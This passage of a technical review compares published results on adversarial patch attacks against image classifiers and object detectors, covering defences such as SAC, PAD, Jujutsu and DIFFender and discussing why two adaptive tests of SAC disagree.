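Dutta and Zhang tested six defences on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. Each patch was an 84×84 square covering 14% of the image, and was meant to make the classifier label the image a toaster. Of the six defences, only SAC has a segmenter trained on patched images. Jujutsu, like digital watermarking, looks for influential regions, while DIFFender and DiffPAD use diffusion models. The table gives each attack's success rate after defence, in percent. The averages in the last column are calculated from the published scores.

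| Defence | Google Patch (toaster sticker) | LaVAN (visible noise) | GDPA (partly transparent) | PGD (budget 16/255) | IAP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2.7 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 100 | 25.1 |
| Digital watermarking | 1.4 | 54.0 | 1.3 | 79.0 | 89.8 | 45.1 |
| Jujutsu | 0.0 | 0.3 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 99.8 | 57.8 |
| Jedi | 46.8 | 50.9 | 67.1 | 68.2 | 78.6 | 62.3 |
| DiffPAD | 33.2 | 39.8 | 52.1 | 92.1 | 98.6 | 63.2 |
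| DIFFender | 35.5 | 53.2 | 57.0 | 95.7 | 99.8 | 68.2 |

SAC has the best average, and it was the only defence that kept all four conventional attacks below 12%, so it worked in this set-up. But it gave no protection against IAP, which was the worst result for any defence against a single attack, and an attacker who knew this would use IAP.

Dutta and Zhang optimized these patches against the undefended classifier, without SAC or any other defence. The attack was therefore not adaptive, and the 100% comes from the patches' unfamiliar appearance alone.

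SAC stopped most of the PGD patches even though their attack budget was below the lowest that SAC's developers tried, so a small budget can't explain the result by itself. More likely, SAC's segmenter responds to the noise-like pattern that PGD leaves even at low strength, while IAP follows the texture and colour of the picture. But IAP also positions its patch carefully, and Dutta and Zhang did not measure how much the blending and the placement each help against SAC.

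SAC's training budget allowed patches of any colour, so it also covered IAP patches, but this did not by itself prepare the segmenter for them.

The invisible version suits an attacker who can edit the image file. For printing, Dutta and Zhang made visible patches, starting from a picture of a sticker, and aimed for any wrong answer rather than a particular one. These patches succeeded 70% of the time on average, over five photographs of each of five kinds of object. Invisible patches also work less well when they are small. With no defence, their success rate against a transformer classifier fell from 99.4% when they covered 14% of the image to 72.2% when they covered 2%. All of these tests used classifiers, so it is unknown how well such patches would get past SAC when it protects an object detector.

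### Two adaptive tests of SAC disagree

Liu and colleagues found that an adaptive attack with 100-pixel squares on COCO lowered SAC's mAP by only one point more than an ordinary attack did. But Zheng and colleagues, who also ran adaptive attacks, describe SAC as "easily bypassed". They show the scores only in a chart without exact values, so the size of the drop is hard to compare.

The two groups may have used the same method to get past SAC's segmenter. Zheng and colleagues say they replicated the original adaptive attack for the five defences, including SAC, whose developers had published one. The rest of the two groups' set-ups differed.

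| | Liu and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A new one for each image and position | One for many images, with smooth colours favoured |
| Position | One random position | On every person |
| Aim | Raise the detector's overall loss | Hide people |
| Score | mAP over all classes | AP for persons |

The difference in the first row should have made the test by SAC's developers, Liu and colleagues, the harder one, because a patch made for a single image is the stronger kind. If both searches had found the best possible patches, this difference alone would have given SAC a lower score in that test than in the other.

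The most likely explanation is that the two attacks started from different kinds of patch. Liu and colleagues' attacker had to hide PGD noise from a segmenter trained on PGD noise that was optimized to evade it. Zheng and colleagues' universal patches were already hard for SAC to detect, even without an adaptive attack, so an adaptive attacker starting from them would have much less to change. If so, both results are correct, and SAC resists adaptive attacks only when the patches resemble those in its training set.

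The attacker's aim could also matter. An attacker who only needs to lower the detector's confidence scores for people may have more freedom to evade the segmenter than one who tries to raise the detector's loss on everything.

Blanking a patch on a person also hides part of the person. This lowers the score under both ordinary and adaptive attacks, so it can't explain why adapting the attack made the results worse. The patches' position may still matter, because patches on distant people are small, and a segmenter that barely responds to a small patch may be easier to suppress completely.

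Zheng and colleagues describe their patches in general as universal, but SAC's original adaptive attack makes a new patch for each image, so it is unclear which kind they used when they replicated it. If they made a new patch for each image, the two tests no longer differ on the first row of the table, and the conflict between their results is harder to explain. Researchers could find out which difference matters by running Liu and colleagues' attack with the patches moved onto people, and then with the aim changed to hiding those people.

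### Does PAD resist adaptive attack?

In the same test, the adaptive attack had little effect on PAD. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to PAD's use of SAM, the network that outlines regions, and its reliance on differences in content. They say both make an attack hard to optimize.

A defence that is difficult to optimize against can still be weak. Zheng and colleagues could not trace gradients through PAD, so they gave the attack a substitute objective of keeping the patch similar to its surroundings in content and image properties. The attack therefore got no feedback from PAD's actual output about which changes would help. Researchers call this problem obfuscated gradients, and Zheng and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that warns that it creates a false sense of security.

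SAM is a neural network, so in principle it has gradients. An attacker might approximate the yes-or-no steps around it, as Liu and colleagues did for SAC's thresholds. Until someone tries such a stronger attack, the result shows only that PAD withstood one indirect attack.

The score after defence may be high because PAD still found the patches, or because the requirement that they blend in left them too weak to fool the detector. Measuring how much the same patches lower the score without PAD would separate these explanations, but Zheng and colleagues do not describe doing this.

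If the patches in this test were universal, as in the rest of the benchmark, they were also badly suited to defeating PAD. PAD compares a region with its surroundings, and one fixed patch can't match every background. An attacker who makes a new patch for each image can match the surroundings much more closely. IAP does this and still succeeds on 99.5% of images against an undefended ResNet-50, so a patch can blend in and remain effective, at least against a classifier. Dutta and Zhang did not test PAD.

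Zheng and colleagues similarly consider two other defences, DIFFender and Jedi, relatively robust. They argue that the randomness of DIFFender's diffusion model makes an adaptive attack hard to train, and that lowering a patch's entropy to evade Jedi also makes the patch less effective. In Dutta and Zhang's test, the IAP attack succeeded on 99.8% of images with DIFFender and 78.6% with Jedi. IAP used no gradients from either defence, so making those gradients hard to compute would not have stopped it.
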